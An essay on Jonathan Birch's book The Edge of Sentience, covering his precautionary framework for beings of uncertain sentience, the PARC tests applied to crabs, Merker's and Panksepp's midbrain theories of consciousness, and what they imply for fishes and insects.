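# Jonathan Birch's The Edge of Sentience and Its Use of Subcortical Theories of Consciousness

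## What the book asks and how its precautionary framework works

Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) sets out a way to make public policy for beings whose capacity to feel is in doubt. Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, considers unresponsive patients with brain injuries, human fetuses, fishes and invertebrates, brain tissue grown from stem cells, and artificial intelligence, among other cases. Hospitals, farms, laboratories and governments have to act in these cases without an agreed scientific theory of consciousness that would settle them, and Birch thinks it fanciful to expect one soon.

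Doctors have sometimes been confident that their patients could feel nothing, and been wrong. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed that she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. Once she could use a keyboard, she reported that the suctioning through her mouth had frightened her, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. The 80,000 Hours interview *Jonathan Birch on the edge cases of sentience and why they matter* gives a similar example. As late as the 1980s, it seems, surgeons on both sides of the Atlantic commonly operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic, and practice changed only after a public outcry and after scientists had looked for evidence.

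Birch wants policy to err on the side of caution because treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing tends to do it terrible harm, whereas the opposite mistake wastes money and attention, harms that are usually smaller and easier to control. The difference is smaller in some cases, such as a ban on research with human brain tissue, which could delay treatments that people need. Birch also recognizes that "err on the side of caution" gives almost no guidance by itself, since people could use it to defend anything from a token gesture to a ruinously expensive ban. Most of his framework is about how to choose a response within that range.

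### Sentience, valence and the brain

Birch uses "sentience" to mean the capacity to have valenced experiences, meaning ones that feel good or bad, such as pain, hunger, relief and delight. A state is an experience if there is something it is like to be in it.

Birch's definition of sentience is stricter than the one some scientists use. In 2022 a research team grew a network of about a million neurons from human stem cells and mouse embryos, connected it to the video game Pong, and described it as sentient because it adapted to incoming signals. Birch objects that every living cell would probably meet that standard. Sentience in his sense also requires more than consciousness. A creature whose only experience resembled television static, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, would be conscious but not sentient.

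Birch's definition of sentience includes valence because the badness of a feeling like agony seems to be what matters about it. A drug that turned a patient's agony into equally intense pleasure would transform medicine, while one that left the agony as bad as ever but made the patient drowsy would be a minor aid at best. Philosophers disagree about what valence is. Some take it to be a raw quality of experience, others a way of representing a thing as good or bad for oneself, and others a kind of inner command for more or less of the same. They all accept that it exists, which is all Birch's definition requires.

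The definition doesn't require intelligence, self-awareness or even pain as humans know it. Limited evidence suggests that sharks have injury detectors in the head but not in the rest of the body. Birch speculates that a serious wound might feel to a shark somewhat as sepsis feels to some people, as a sense that everything is going badly wrong at once, without a specific location.

Only mammals have a neocortex, the six-layered outer part of the brain. All vertebrates, including fish, have a midbrain. In mammals it lies deep beneath the neocortex, at the top of the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. Many theories of consciousness tie experience to the cortex or to something that functions similarly, but a few researchers hold that midbrain mechanisms suffice for a simple form of feeling. If they are right, sentience probably extends to every vertebrate and perhaps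 to insects, which have a brain structure with comparable functions. Birch does not endorse this view, but he relies only on the weaker claim that it might well be true.

### What reasonable people can disagree about

That weaker claim depends on a way to tell live possibilities from fantasies. Birch calls the space of live possibilities the zone of reasonable disagreement. It contains the scientific, metaphysical and ethical positions that a reasonable person could hold after consulting all the evidence now available. For Birch, a reasonable person responds to evidence and argument, wants to reach agreement, does not take wanton risks and does not have abhorrent values.

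Birch marks the edges of the zone of reasonable disagreement with three caricatures of people outside it. The first insists that antibacterial soap causes bacteria appalling pain unless you first soak your hands in orange juice. Nobody has a complete theory of sentience that could refute him, but he wants other people to change how they live and has no evidence to offer them. The second holds, with Descartes, that consciousness depends on the pineal gland, and ignores the evidence by refusing to read anything published since Descartes. The third thinks that humans, as the top predator, should make other animals suffer as much as possible, and no one needs to debate those values.

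A view can belong to the zone even if Birch rejects it. He rejects epiphenomenalism, the doctrine that experiences have no effects on the physical world, but counts it as reasonable so long as its defenders are not dogmatic about it. He also dislikes the label "sentience denier" for scientists who doubt that fishes feel pain. Unlike someone who denies that DNA is a double helix, these scientists are not rejecting a settled result.

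Birch thinks researchers could agree on a list of five realistic positions about which brain mechanisms sentience requires, while disagreeing about which position is correct. He calls this agreement a meta-consensus. Much of what follows depends on it, because it determines which possibilities a government has to take seriously.

### Candidates and investigation priorities

A system is a *sentience candidate*, in Birch's terms, when the evidence about it meets two conditions:

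- it implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore when making policy that affects the system;
- it is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare, and to design and assess precautions.

An *investigation priority* falls short of this standard but meets two conditions of its own:

- further research could plausibly lead people to recognise it as a candidate;
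- human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

Birch demands rich evidence before something counts as a candidate because the label is supposed to start a discussion of particular precautions. If nobody knows what harms an animal or what would help it, that discussion would be guesswork. The demand doesn't imply that an animal's capacity to suffer depends on how much scientists have studied it. When the evidence is missing, the better response is to get it urgently, so a neglected animal that humans farm by the million could well be a priority. A brain-dead patient is neither a candidate nor a priority, because none of the five positions leaves room for feeling after brain death, even though the spinal cord may go on working.

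Birch rejects two alternatives to his threshold. The first is to protect anything in which science cannot conclusively rule out sentience. He thinks this is "too low a bar", because the theory of sentience is too immature to conclusively rule it out in anything, even bacteria. The second is to protect a being only once it is more likely than not to be sentient. He replies that people can be reckless or negligent even when harm is not probable. For example, someone might honestly doubt that birds feel anything, since their brains differ a good deal from those of mammals, but it would still be wrong for that person to boil a bird alive.

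Birch sets the threshold for candidates below "likely" but gives no figure. British officials use a standard chart of probability terms on which "realistic possibility" starts at 40 per cent. Birch finds that cutoff unwarranted, and he points out that people do not agree on precise probabilities in these cases. The vagueness seems honest, but it means that two careful committees could classify the same animal differently.

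They could do so even if they agreed on all the science, because the judgement is partly about values. The scientific questions are which theories have real evidence behind them and whether this system has the structures or behaviour those theories identify. The evaluative question is whether the resulting possibility is serious enough that ignoring it would be irresponsible. Birch openly calls the judgement "mixed", but he still assigns it to panels of experts. This is in slight tension with his wish, discussed below, to keep experts from imposing their values on everyone else. The problem is limited, since the label obliges people to consider precautions but not to adopt any.

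Birch (2025) summarises the book in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, which appeared in the journal *Animal Sentience* with 21 commentaries by other researchers. In the abstract, he proposes that decision-makers replace the question "Is it sentient?" with the question whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. He makes the same proposal in the book, but only after several chapters of groundwork. The new question is practical because people can answer it with the evidence they already have.

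### Three principles

Birch adds three ethical principles because the labels do not create duties by themselves. He keeps the principles minimal so that people with very different moralities can accept them, from a Kantian who thinks we owe animals nothing directly to a Jain ascetic who sweeps insects from his path.

The basic principle is that we ought, at minimum, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible on any reasonable ethical view, such as torturing an animal for fun, or if the activity is defensible but those engaged in it fail to take proportionate precautions. Precautions are proportionate if they do enough, given how bad the risk is and how good the reasons are for running it. Some earlier formulas required people to reduce harm to animals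 as far as "reasonably possible". Birch thinks this assumes more agreement than exists. It is reasonably possible to give up farming animals, or to give up driving, which accidentally kills a great many of them, but there is no consensus that we must.

His next principle extends this duty to cases of doubt. Anyone who makes decisions that create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate must consider what precautions would be proportionate. This applies even to a cook who is sure that crabs feel nothing. He is negligent if he has never looked into the evidence, and reckless if he knows it and ignores it. The abstract of the précis says more bluntly that failing to consider precautions for a candidate is negligent. Considering precautions might still lead to no action. If dust mites turned out to be candidates, for example, people might find no proportionate way to help them.

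According to the last principle, these assessments should come from informed, inclusive and democratic processes, which should revisit them periodically and whenever significant new evidence emerges.

Birch's argument starts from the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering and doesn't presuppose a general precautionary principle. He doubts that any such principle is true. A person could therefore reject precautionary thinking about chemicals or the climate and still accept it about sentience.

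John Adenitire of Queen Mary, University of London, objects in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026) that seeking consensus risks producing only a minimal standard of protection, and that Birch may lower it further by accommodating philosophers who deny animals any moral status. Adenitire prefers a rights-based approach, though he grants that governments are less likely to adopt it. Birch's phrase "at minimum" leaves individuals free to do more, but it does not answer the worry about policy, where the level of protection will depend on what the public is willing to call proportionate.

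### The PARC tests, applied to crabs

Birch wants the public to make that decision because he fears what he calls the tyranny of expert values. When epidemiologists advised the British government to close schools in March 2020, they implicitly judged that relieving intensive care wards justified the harm to children. They may have been right, but nobody had consulted the public. Birch would have such trade-offs considered by a citizens' panel of at least 150 people, selected to represent the population. They would hear from experts and then deliberate in groups of 10 to 25. The panel could bring in extra members to represent those who cannot speak for themselves, including animals. It would then make a recommendation to elected politicians.

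Birch offers four tests to structure the citizens' discussion: permissibility in principle, adequacy, reasonable necessity and consistency (PARC). At each stage, experts supply the facts and the citizens settle the questions of value. For example, a panel might consider a rule that anyone killing crabs for food must stun them electrically before boiling them. Birch does not apply the tests to this rule one by one, but his definitions and his evidence on slaughter show how a panel might.

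A precaution fails the test of permissibility in principle if it violates an absolute human right, such as freedom from torture or freedom of conscience, or if it departs so far from shared moral values that the panel sees no point in discussing it further. Compulsory stunning should pass easily, since it causes fishmongers and restaurants only some expense and inconvenience.

Adequacy requires the precaution to bring the risk down to an acceptable level or, where no option can do that, to achieve the best reduction that any permissible option offers. The panel would first hear the evidence against boiling. Fregin and Bickmeyer recorded intense nervous activity that began when the animals entered boiling water and lasted for more than a minute, sometimes for two and a half. The panel would then hear about stunning. In lobsters and crayfish, a leading commercial stunner set off something like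 a seizure, followed by ten to sixty minutes without any response to touch. When the team put stunned crayfish into boiling water, the neural response was much weaker but did not vanish. Nobody knows whether the animals were unconscious. Birch concludes that one precaution is not enough, and that people should stun a crab, kill it quickly by mechanical means and only then boil it.

A total ban on killing crabs would eliminate the risk, so if a ban is among the options, the panel can always reach an acceptable level of risk and the fallback about the "best reduction" never applies. The decision then depends on how much risk the panel will accept. Experts can estimate how much each method reduces the risk, but they have no special authority on how much is tolerable.

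*Reasonable necessity* means that the precaution must not impose burdens beyond those reasonably needed for adequacy. The total ban would probably fail this test if the panel had decided that stunning followed by a quick kill is adequate. The test also applies to details such as training. Slaughterhouse workers in England need a certificate of competence, which takes three months of training. Birch thinks that this may be excessive for people who kill crabs and lobsters, but that a single day surely would not be.

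*Consistency* requires the panel to reconcile the precaution with how society handles comparable risks, or to justify the difference. If the law expects trained people to slaughter vertebrates humanely, the panel needs a better reason than the lack of a backbone to leave the killing of crabs unregulated. The panel may depart from past practice, but it should know when it is doing so and have reasons. Consistency also covers new dangers that the precaution creates, and stunning may create one. Fregin and Bickmeyer report that the shock paralyses the animal. If some crabs stay conscious while paralysed, the rule would remove the visible signs of distress but leave some of the suffering, which is a reason to insist on the mechanical kill as well.

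## Merker, Panksepp and the range of theories Birch takes seriously

Birch takes the case that feeling can arise below the cortex mainly from two neuroscientists, Bjorn Merker and Jaak Panksepp. Merker asked what consciousness does for an animal, and Panksepp studied emotion, but both gave the midbrain the central role.

### Merker's theory

Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, revived Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper's idea from the 1950s that the brain completes its highest integration in the upper brainstem. Penfield and Jasper treated severe epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex from patients who were awake under local anaesthetic, and they talked with the patients throughout. They drew their conclusion from about 750 of these operations, reporting that the loss of cortex took away particular abilities but did not interrupt consciousness.

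Merker's own version starts from a problem of control. An animal has many needs but can usually do only one thing at a time. It has to settle which object to act on, which movement to make and which need comes first, and each choice depends on the others. For example, a thirsty animal already running towards a distant pool may do better to keep going than to turn back for a nearer one.

Merker calls this three-way dependence the selection triangle, and he assigns each corner to a midbrain structure:

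- The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, stacks maps from sight, hearing and touch on top of one another, and so represents the surroundings.
- The substantia nigra supplies information about possible actions.
- The periaqueductal gray (PAG) supplies motivation, including defence, aggression and responses to pain.

Merker proposes that these structures together run a simple model of reality, in which a body moves in a stable world under the influence of feelings that reflect its needs. On this theory, being conscious means occupying the viewpoint at the centre of the model. Merker uses breathing to explain why people feel some bodily needs and not others. The brain regulates breathing unconsciously while the gases in the blood stay within normal limits. When the gases go outside those limits, the person panics, because she now has to act on her surroundings to get air.

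The cortex greatly enriches this model, but Merker thinks a basic form of experience is possible without a cortex. Birch compares the cortex's role in this theory to that of a computer's graphics card rather than its central processor.

Some of the anatomy supports Merker's view. No motor nerve starts above the midbrain, so anything the cortex contributes to behaviour has to pass through the narrow top of the brainstem. Sherman and Usrey (2026), in *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution*, likewise argue that the cortex controls behaviour indirectly, through older motor centres beneath it. Their subject is behaviour, though, and a structure could have final control over what an animal does without being where feeling occurs.

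Merker's most striking evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who have fluid in place of most of the cortex, often because of a stroke before birth. Doctors routinely classed these children as vegetative. Merker joined an internet group for their families, read more than 26,000 messages, and in 2004 spent a week with five of the children, mostly around a visit to Disney World. He saw them smile, laugh, fuss and arch their backs in ways that fitted what was going on. They preferred some toys and tunes to others, and a few had learned to work a switch that turned on a favourite toy.

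Neither Merker nor the parents were neutral observers. But Shewmon and colleagues had earlier assessed four such children under good conditions and judged all of them conscious by the ordinary standards of a neurological examination.

Merker argues that surviving scraps of cortex don't explain the behaviour, because they often don't work and are in the wrong place. Some visual cortex commonly survives and auditory cortex rarely does, yet these children usually hear better than they see. This is a good argument about hearing but a weaker one about emotion, since tissue along the midline of the frontal lobes sometimes survives too. Merker also cites a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She smiled, although a post-mortem found no neural tissue above the thalamus, the relay station between brainstem and cortex.

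Alain Morin objected, in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), that nothing these children do seems to require reflective consciousness. Merker never claimed that their behavior requires it, and sentience in Birch's sense doesn't require it either. A more serious worry is that the children might do all this without feeling anything, and the main reason for that worry is blindsight.

### The blindsight objection

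People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When experimenters make them guess about objects there, they do much better than chance. The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight. He said he had lost all vision to his right, but in some experiments he could almost always tell which way an unseen object was moving.

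In blindsight, visual information typically travels through the superior colliculus, one of Merker's three structures. If the midbrain is enough for experience, it seems that people with blindsight should consciously see something in their blind field. The usual conclusion is that the brainstem is like a television's power cable, which is necessary for the picture but not part of it.

Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, replies that the patients do see something, very poorly, and don't report it. His argument relies on signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how people detect faint signals. A stimulus produces an internal response that varies from trial to trial, and so does background noise. A person's sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two responses divided by their common standard deviation. Whether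 she says "I saw it" also depends on her criterion, which is how strong a response she requires before saying yes. If her criterion is strict, she will deny seeing things that she saw faintly. But if she has to say which of two intervals contained the stimulus, she can pick the one with the stronger response, and her criterion no longer matters. So we would expect a cautious person with weak conscious vision to guess well and still deny seeing the stimulus. GY once described a moving stimulus as "a black shadow moving on a black background".

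Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that GY was sometimes aware of fast, high-contrast movement, but their case concerns faint stimuli that stay still or move slowly. They cite an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the stimuli in GY's good field until he did equally well in both fields. He still reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials in the good field and only 3 per cent in the blind one. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers in both fields, so he was not generally more cautious about the blind one, but his high bets in the blind field predicted correct answers less well.

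Phillips can say that GY used a stricter criterion for the blind field because the experiences there were so unlike normal vision. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc. People with normal sight are not very flexible about using different criteria in different places, and GY had decades to get used to any strange experiences he had.

The two sides also disagree about a more technical result. In theory, *d′* in a two-choice task should be √2 times *d′* in a yes-or-no detection task. Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's results fitted this ratio in his good field and for moving stimuli in his blind field. For static stimuli in his blind field, his detection was worse than his choices predicted. Phillips suggests that GY's criterion varied from trial to trial, which would make his detection look worse than it was. Michel and Lau answer that it may have varied because he had no conscious experience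 to base it on.

Michel and Lau seem to have the stronger argument here, at least for static stimuli. Birch also thinks that Phillips's view deserves its minority status, though he still counts it as reasonable. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* argues that a cleaner experiment would not settle the matter, because researchers disagree on the theoretical question of how sensitivity and criterion relate to consciousness.

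Merker's paper also suggests a reply that does not depend on Phillips. A cat that loses the visual areas on one side of its cortex seems blind on the opposite side. Removing the superior colliculus on the undamaged side of the brain then restores its ability to turn towards moving objects. The first operation had also disabled a midbrain mechanism, by upsetting the balance between the two sides. Blindsight may therefore not show what a healthy midbrain can do, although nobody knows whether the cat's restored vision came with any experience.

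### Panksepp, LeDoux and raw feelings

Panksepp directly addressed Birch's question about good and bad feelings, which even a settled theory of blindsight would leave open. He proposed seven emotional systems, each with its own raw feeling: SEEKING, FEAR, RAGE, CARE, LUST, PANIC and PLAY. He believed mechanisms in the midbrain, above all the PAG, generated these feelings without help from thought. He held that all mammals share the seven systems, and considered their existence in other animals plausible but unproven.

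Panksepp's evidence came largely from experiments on animals. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, a region just above the brainstem, made rats behave as if enraged, afraid, expectant or panicked, while stimulation of the neocortex hardly ever produced emotional responses. He at first located the feelings in the hypothalamus, but later in the PAG, because all the relevant parts of the hypothalamus send signals there. He also cited studies from the 1940s in which slight damage to the PAG of cats and monkeys sapped their motivation, even to eat, and heavier damage left them unresponsive. Finally, he and his colleagues destroyed the neocortex of newborn rats and found that the animals still grew up to play in a largely normal way.

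Joseph LeDoux, who spent much of his career studying fear in rats, accepts most of these facts but denies that they are about feeling. In his two-system model, circuits below the cortex unconsciously produce freezing, sweating and a racing heart. A person feels afraid only when the cortex represents that activity again. Sweating at a frightening picture would then be like pulling a hand off a hot stove, a reflex that pain usually accompanies but does not cause.

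LeDoux can explain each of Panksepp's findings without accepting that subcortical activity is enough for feeling. He can say that stimulation triggers behaviour but no feeling, that damage to the PAG removes something consciousness depends on but that the PAG doesn't generate it, and that the rats play without enjoying it. Human evidence does not settle the disagreement. Merker notes that stimulating the PAG in conscious people evokes powerful emotional reactions, but those people have a working cortex, which may be necessary for the feelings.

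Panksepp's supporters can do the same with the evidence for unconscious emotion. Winkielman and colleagues showed thirsty volunteers faces too briefly for them to report. Those who saw happy faces went on to drink 280 per cent more of a soft drink than those who saw angry ones, yet their ratings of their own mood did not change to match. The faces may have influenced them unconsciously, or they may have felt slightly better or worse without detecting the difference. Many priming studies of this kind have also failed to replicate. In another experiment, researchers told 19 people to use their feelings to judge the emotion in faces they could not consciously see. These participants did no better than the controls, but only four of them had tried to follow the instruction, so the result gives LeDoux little support.

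*What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* points out that rats without a neocortex can also find their way by landmarks and learn to avoid painful stimuli, and that writers have used these facts to argue both for and against widespread consciousness. If such behaviour is evidence of feeling, the cortex seems unnecessary for feeling, but if it isn't, an intact rat's behaviour is also weaker evidence than most people assume. Neither Panksepp nor LeDoux has a result that the other cannot explain, and Birch thinks it would be unreasonable to be certain of either view.

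### The five positions

The five positions in Birch's proposed meta-consensus run from the least inclusive to the most:

- R1: Sentience requires distinctively primate brain mechanisms, for example in the granular prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Other animals lack it.
- R2: Sentience requires mechanisms distinctive to the mammalian neocortex. Animals other than mammals lack it.
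- R3: Sentience requires the neocortex in mammals, but other brain mechanisms with relevantly similar functions can also achieve it.
- R4: Even in mammals, mechanisms below the cortex that crucially involve the midbrain can achieve at least a minimal form of sentience. Invertebrates lack it.
- R5: As R4, except that other mechanisms with functions relevantly similar to the midbrain's, such as the central complex in insects, can achieve it too.

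Birch puts Edmund Rolls, who ties consciousness to a sophisticated form of thought, at R1. LeDoux has sometimes seemed sympathetic to R1, but in his recent work he ties the primate mechanisms only to the more demanding kinds of consciousness and allows for a simpler kind in many more animals. R2 includes John Eccles and Stuart Hameroff, who give a special role to certain large neurons in the neocortex.

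Many of the best-known theories of consciousness belong at R3. Stanislas Dehaene thinks information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Hakwan Lau thinks a perception becomes conscious when the brain marks it as a reliable guide to the world, and Victor Lamme thinks this happens when signals loop back within the sensory areas. Edelman (2007), in *Consciousness without corticocentrism*, comes close to R3 in his reply to Merker. He welcomes the shift from shared anatomy to shared function, but thinks complex interactions like those between thalamus and cortex were central to the appearance of consciousness.

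Antonio Damasio falls between R3 and R4 because he stresses both the midbrain and parts of the cortex. Merker, Panksepp and Mark Solms are neutral between R4 and R5. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, who compare the insect central complex with the vertebrate midbrain, hold R5. Several other pairs of authors and the philosopher Michael Tye also hold R5.

The positions give different verdicts on a dog, a crow, a trout and a honeybee:

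| | Dog | Crow | Trout | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No | No | No | No |
| R2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| R3 | Yes | Probably | Open | Open |
| R4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| R5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the central complex is similar enough |

The dog is the easy case, because it has both a neocortex and a midbrain. Only R1 rules it out.

The crow has no neocortex, but it has a pallium, a forebrain region that seems to have similar functions. Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to report whether they had seen a very faint stimulus by moving their heads into or out of a beam of light. A later cue indicated which movement meant yes, so the researchers could distinguish seeing from preparing to move. Activity in part of the pallium predicted the birds' reports. The training took tens of thousands of trials, and Birch points out that with that much practice a human could probably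 learn to "report" a stimulus unconsciously. The study still makes the crow a much stronger case under R3 than the trout.

Whether a trout counts as sentient on R3 depends on which functions of the neocortex matter. If looping signals in sensory areas are enough, as on Lamme's theory, a trout might well qualify. Lau's theory requires more, and it is harder to say whether a trout has it. Husband, in *Of cortex and consciousness*, thinks the connections between the midbrain roof and the pallium in bony fishes are complex enough to support something like sentience. This problem doesn't arise on R4, because a trout has a midbrain.

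For a honeybee to be sentient under R3, some part of its brain would have to perform functions similar to those that matter in the neocortex. Under R5, its central complex would have to perform functions similar to those that matter in the midbrain.

A single realistic position that allows sentience can be enough to make an animal a candidate, given rich enough evidence. R1 therefore doesn't justify neglecting dogs. How far precaution might extend depends on the inclusive positions, so whether R4 and R5 belong on the list matters far more here than whether R1 does.

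### Where the list stops

Birch leaves out theories that make language necessary for consciousness. People who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards, in vivid detail, what they experienced without it.

He also leaves out the cerebellum, at the back and base of the brain. It contains about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet people born without one have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. The number of neurons in a region therefore seems to be a poor guide to its role in consciousness.

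A disconnected spinal cord can't report what it felt, as a recovered patient can, so Birch relies on theory to exclude it. Every theory with substantial evidence behind it gives a crucial role to the forebrain, the midbrain or both.

Farhan Lakhany, a philosopher at San José State University, criticizes this boundary in *Walking the Tightrope* (2026). Birch places biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, within the zone of reasonable disagreement. Yet plants and single-celled organisms cannot become sentience candidates, because Birch requires a kind of evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. Lakhany concludes that Birch must either stay neutral, in which case all life qualifies and the framework gives no guidance, or insist on scientific evidence and so make the sort of theoretical commitment he promised to avoid.

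Birch had not replied to the commentaries in *Animal Sentience* by 1 December 2026, but he anticipates part of this objection in the book. He says a biopsychist can accept R1 to R5 as the positions that currently have enough evidence behind them, while hoping that new evidence will extend the list. He also points out that courts let doctors remove organs from brain-dead donors whose other tissue is still alive, without first considering the case for biopsychism.

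This should satisfy biopsychists who regard their view as a hypothesis that still needs support, but it will not satisfy those who think brain research is the wrong place to look. Birch has to give up some neutrality toward the second group. That is consistent with his promise to treat biopsychists as reasonable people, which does not oblige him to give their view equal weight in policy.

Lakhany could add that LeDoux also denies that Panksepp's animal experiments are evidence about feeling, and Birch still counts Panksepp's theory. But the midbrain theories have some connection to cases where people can say what they feel. Stimulating the PAG in a conscious person produces strong emotion, and biopsychists have no comparable result for bacteria or plants.

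## What the subcortical theories change for fishes, insects, neural organoids and AI

### Fishes

Mammals and birds would be sentience candidates even without the midbrain theories. The case for fishes is less secure, because it is unclear how closely their pallium resembles the neocortex in function. Birch therefore relies mainly on the midbrain positions, R4 and R5, to count fishes as candidates.

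There is also some behavioural evidence for teleosts, a group that includes trout, goldfish, zebrafish and about 96 per cent of all fish species. In one experiment, goldfish had to risk an electric shock to reach food. Their choices depended on both how strong a shock they expected and how hungry they were, which suggests that some central process weighed the two.

Researchers have done very few experiments like this on sharks and rays, or on the jawless lampreys and hagfish, so the case for their sentience depends almost entirely on anatomy. Lampreys belong to the most ancient branch of living vertebrates, yet they have versions of the main brain regions in Merker's theory. In 2005 an expert panel of the European Food Safety Authority recommended, based on the neural evidence, that the law protect jawless fishes used in science. Birch agrees and proposes that all adult vertebrates are sentience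 candidates.

Panksepp stayed agnostic about fishes, which is surprising because they have a PAG much like the mammalian one. He wanted direct evidence of his seven emotional systems, which would mean stimulating the relevant parts of a fish's brain and seeing the fish respond with coordinated rage, fear and so on. Nobody has done this. Merker thinks an animal can feel without those seven systems, as long as it has the control system that his own theory describes, which he argues is as old as the vertebrates. So someone can believe that the midbrain is enough for feeling in a rat but doubt that it is enough in a shark.

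Lampreys also may not meet Birch's definition of a candidate, which requires evidence rich enough to design precautions. Birch classes spiders only as investigation priorities because the evidence about them is too thin for this, although some jumping spiders will look over two routes to their prey and choose the one without a gap. It is not obvious that anyone knows more about what would help a lamprey than about what would help a spider. Birch could reply that findings about goldfish and trout carry over to lampreys because they share the same midbrain structures. That is reasonable, but the case for lampreys would then depend on the midbrain theories both for the possibility that they feel anything and for the relevance of research on other fishes.

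The proposal covers only adults because scientists know little about when the midbrain mechanisms start working in young fish. Five-day-old zebrafish larvae have about 100,000 neurons, a hundredth of the adult number, but already show many of the adults' pain-related behaviours. British and European rules protect fishes used in science only from about that age, and Birch suspects that this is too late.

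### Insects

Insects often ignore injuries that would disable a mammal. Entomologists have seen an insect walk on a crushed foot, pressing as hard as before, and a locust keep feeding while a mantis ate it. Birch thinks local clusters of nerve cells may handle an insect's response to a damaged leg or abdomen, while its brain still registers other things as good or bad. Insects do respond to intense heat, for example.

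The main argument that an insect's brain could produce experience comes from Barron and Klein, in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). It has three premises:

1. In vertebrates, the midbrain builds an integrated model of the animal moving through its surroundings, and this is enough for subjective experience.
2. The central complex of an insect's brain does the same kind of computation.
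3. The midbrain's model is enough because of the general kind of computation involved. The detailed algorithm and the arrangement of the neurons don't matter.

A good deal of neuroscience supports the second premise. When an insect turns, the whole visual scene sweeps across its eyes, and its brain uses a copy of the turning command to cancel the sweep it expects. The central complex also lets the insect hold a course when it briefly loses sight of its landmark. Barron and Klein think vertebrates and insects evolved very different structures to solve the same problems of movement and navigation.

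Birch's earlier paper *The search for invertebrate consciousness* treats this as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory, Merker's account of the midbrain. Insects resemble vertebrates in some ways but not in others, and Merker's account gives a reason to treat one of the resemblances as important.

Critics have mostly attacked the first premise. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* argues that humans need a cerebral cortex to experience anything, and that experiments that removed the superior colliculus undermine Merker's theory. If the midbrain does not produce feeling in vertebrates, a similar structure in insects is no evidence that they feel. Jon Mallatt and a co-author were mostly supportive, but worried that the argument inherited controversial parts of Merker's theory and suggested changes to them.

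In *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse* (2016), Klein and Barron acknowledged that nobody has solved the "hard problem" of why any physical process comes with experience, and argued that scientists should keep studying the structures involved anyway. This is sensible research advice, but it gives a defender of cortical theories no reason to accept the first premise.

Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, call their earlier case a "loose generalization" of Merker and offer a more abstract theory. They start from the choices a foraging bee has to make. She needs nectar and pollen, has limited energy, and must avoid predators and get home. For each possible action, her brain has to estimate a *Q*-value, the reward she can expect from it. Because she has several needs, each *Q*-value is a list of numbers instead of a single score. A flight to one patch of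 flowers might score high for nectar, low for pollen and in between for safety.

To compute these values, the brain has to put sensory information, bodily needs and memories of past rewards into a common form. Klein and Barron call the system that does this a phenomenal interface. It need not contain anything like the simple map that Merker sometimes suggests. In insects, it consists of the central complex working with the mushroom bodies, which store what the insect has learned about the value of things. The mushroom bodies also adjust for the insect's condition, so a smell associated with food attracts the insect only when it is hungry.

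The new theory makes the second premise more precise and gives researchers a better idea of where to look, but it does little to support the first. Klein and Barron openly assume that activity in structures of this kind is sufficient for consciousness, and they accept that their project will have little appeal for people who think a neocortex is necessary.

A chain of uncertain premises can still leave a risk worth considering. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives the first premise a probability of 0.3. She gives the second a probability of 0.5 if the first is true, and the third a probability of 0.5 if the other two are true. The probability that all three are true is then

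0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075,

or about one in thirteen. These numbers are not Birch's. He told 80,000 Hours only that he would give no current theory more than a 50 per cent chance of being correct. A more sceptical person might choose 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives 0.009, or just under one per cent. A one-in-thirteen chance that farmed insects have experiences seems hard to dismiss. One per cent is a more difficult case, and Birch's framework has no numerical threshold that would settle it.

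The overall chance of insect sentience should be somewhat higher than either product, because some of the evidence for it doesn't depend on Merker. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between heated pads that gave access to sugar solution. The bees accepted hotter pads when they expected sweeter solution, and they chose before touching the pad. Bees and fruit flies also show judgement biases. In tests for these biases, an animal learns that one colour, for example, means a reward and another means a punishment, and then sees a colour in between. If a stressful experience makes the animal less willing to take a chance on the ambiguous colour, it is showing a pessimistic bias.

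Many scientists treat judgement biases as a sign of mood in mammals and birds. Birch thinks they make sentience in insects more likely, but he notes that Elizabeth Paul and colleagues were more cautious. They suggested that if even flies have these biases, the biases may not require conscious feeling in any animal. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review further work on emotion, attention, prediction and sleep, and still find no formal certainty that insects are conscious.

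Most of the behavioural evidence comes from bees and fruit flies, but Birch proposes that all adult insects, of which there are about a million known species, are sentience candidates. His reason is that they all have a central complex, and its neurons differ remarkably little between species. He already counts every adult fish as a candidate, based on a shared midbrain and experiments on a few species, and he thinks treating insects differently would be a double standard. Klein and Barron's revision does not seem to undermine this generalisation, since mushroom bodies are also strikingly similar across insects.

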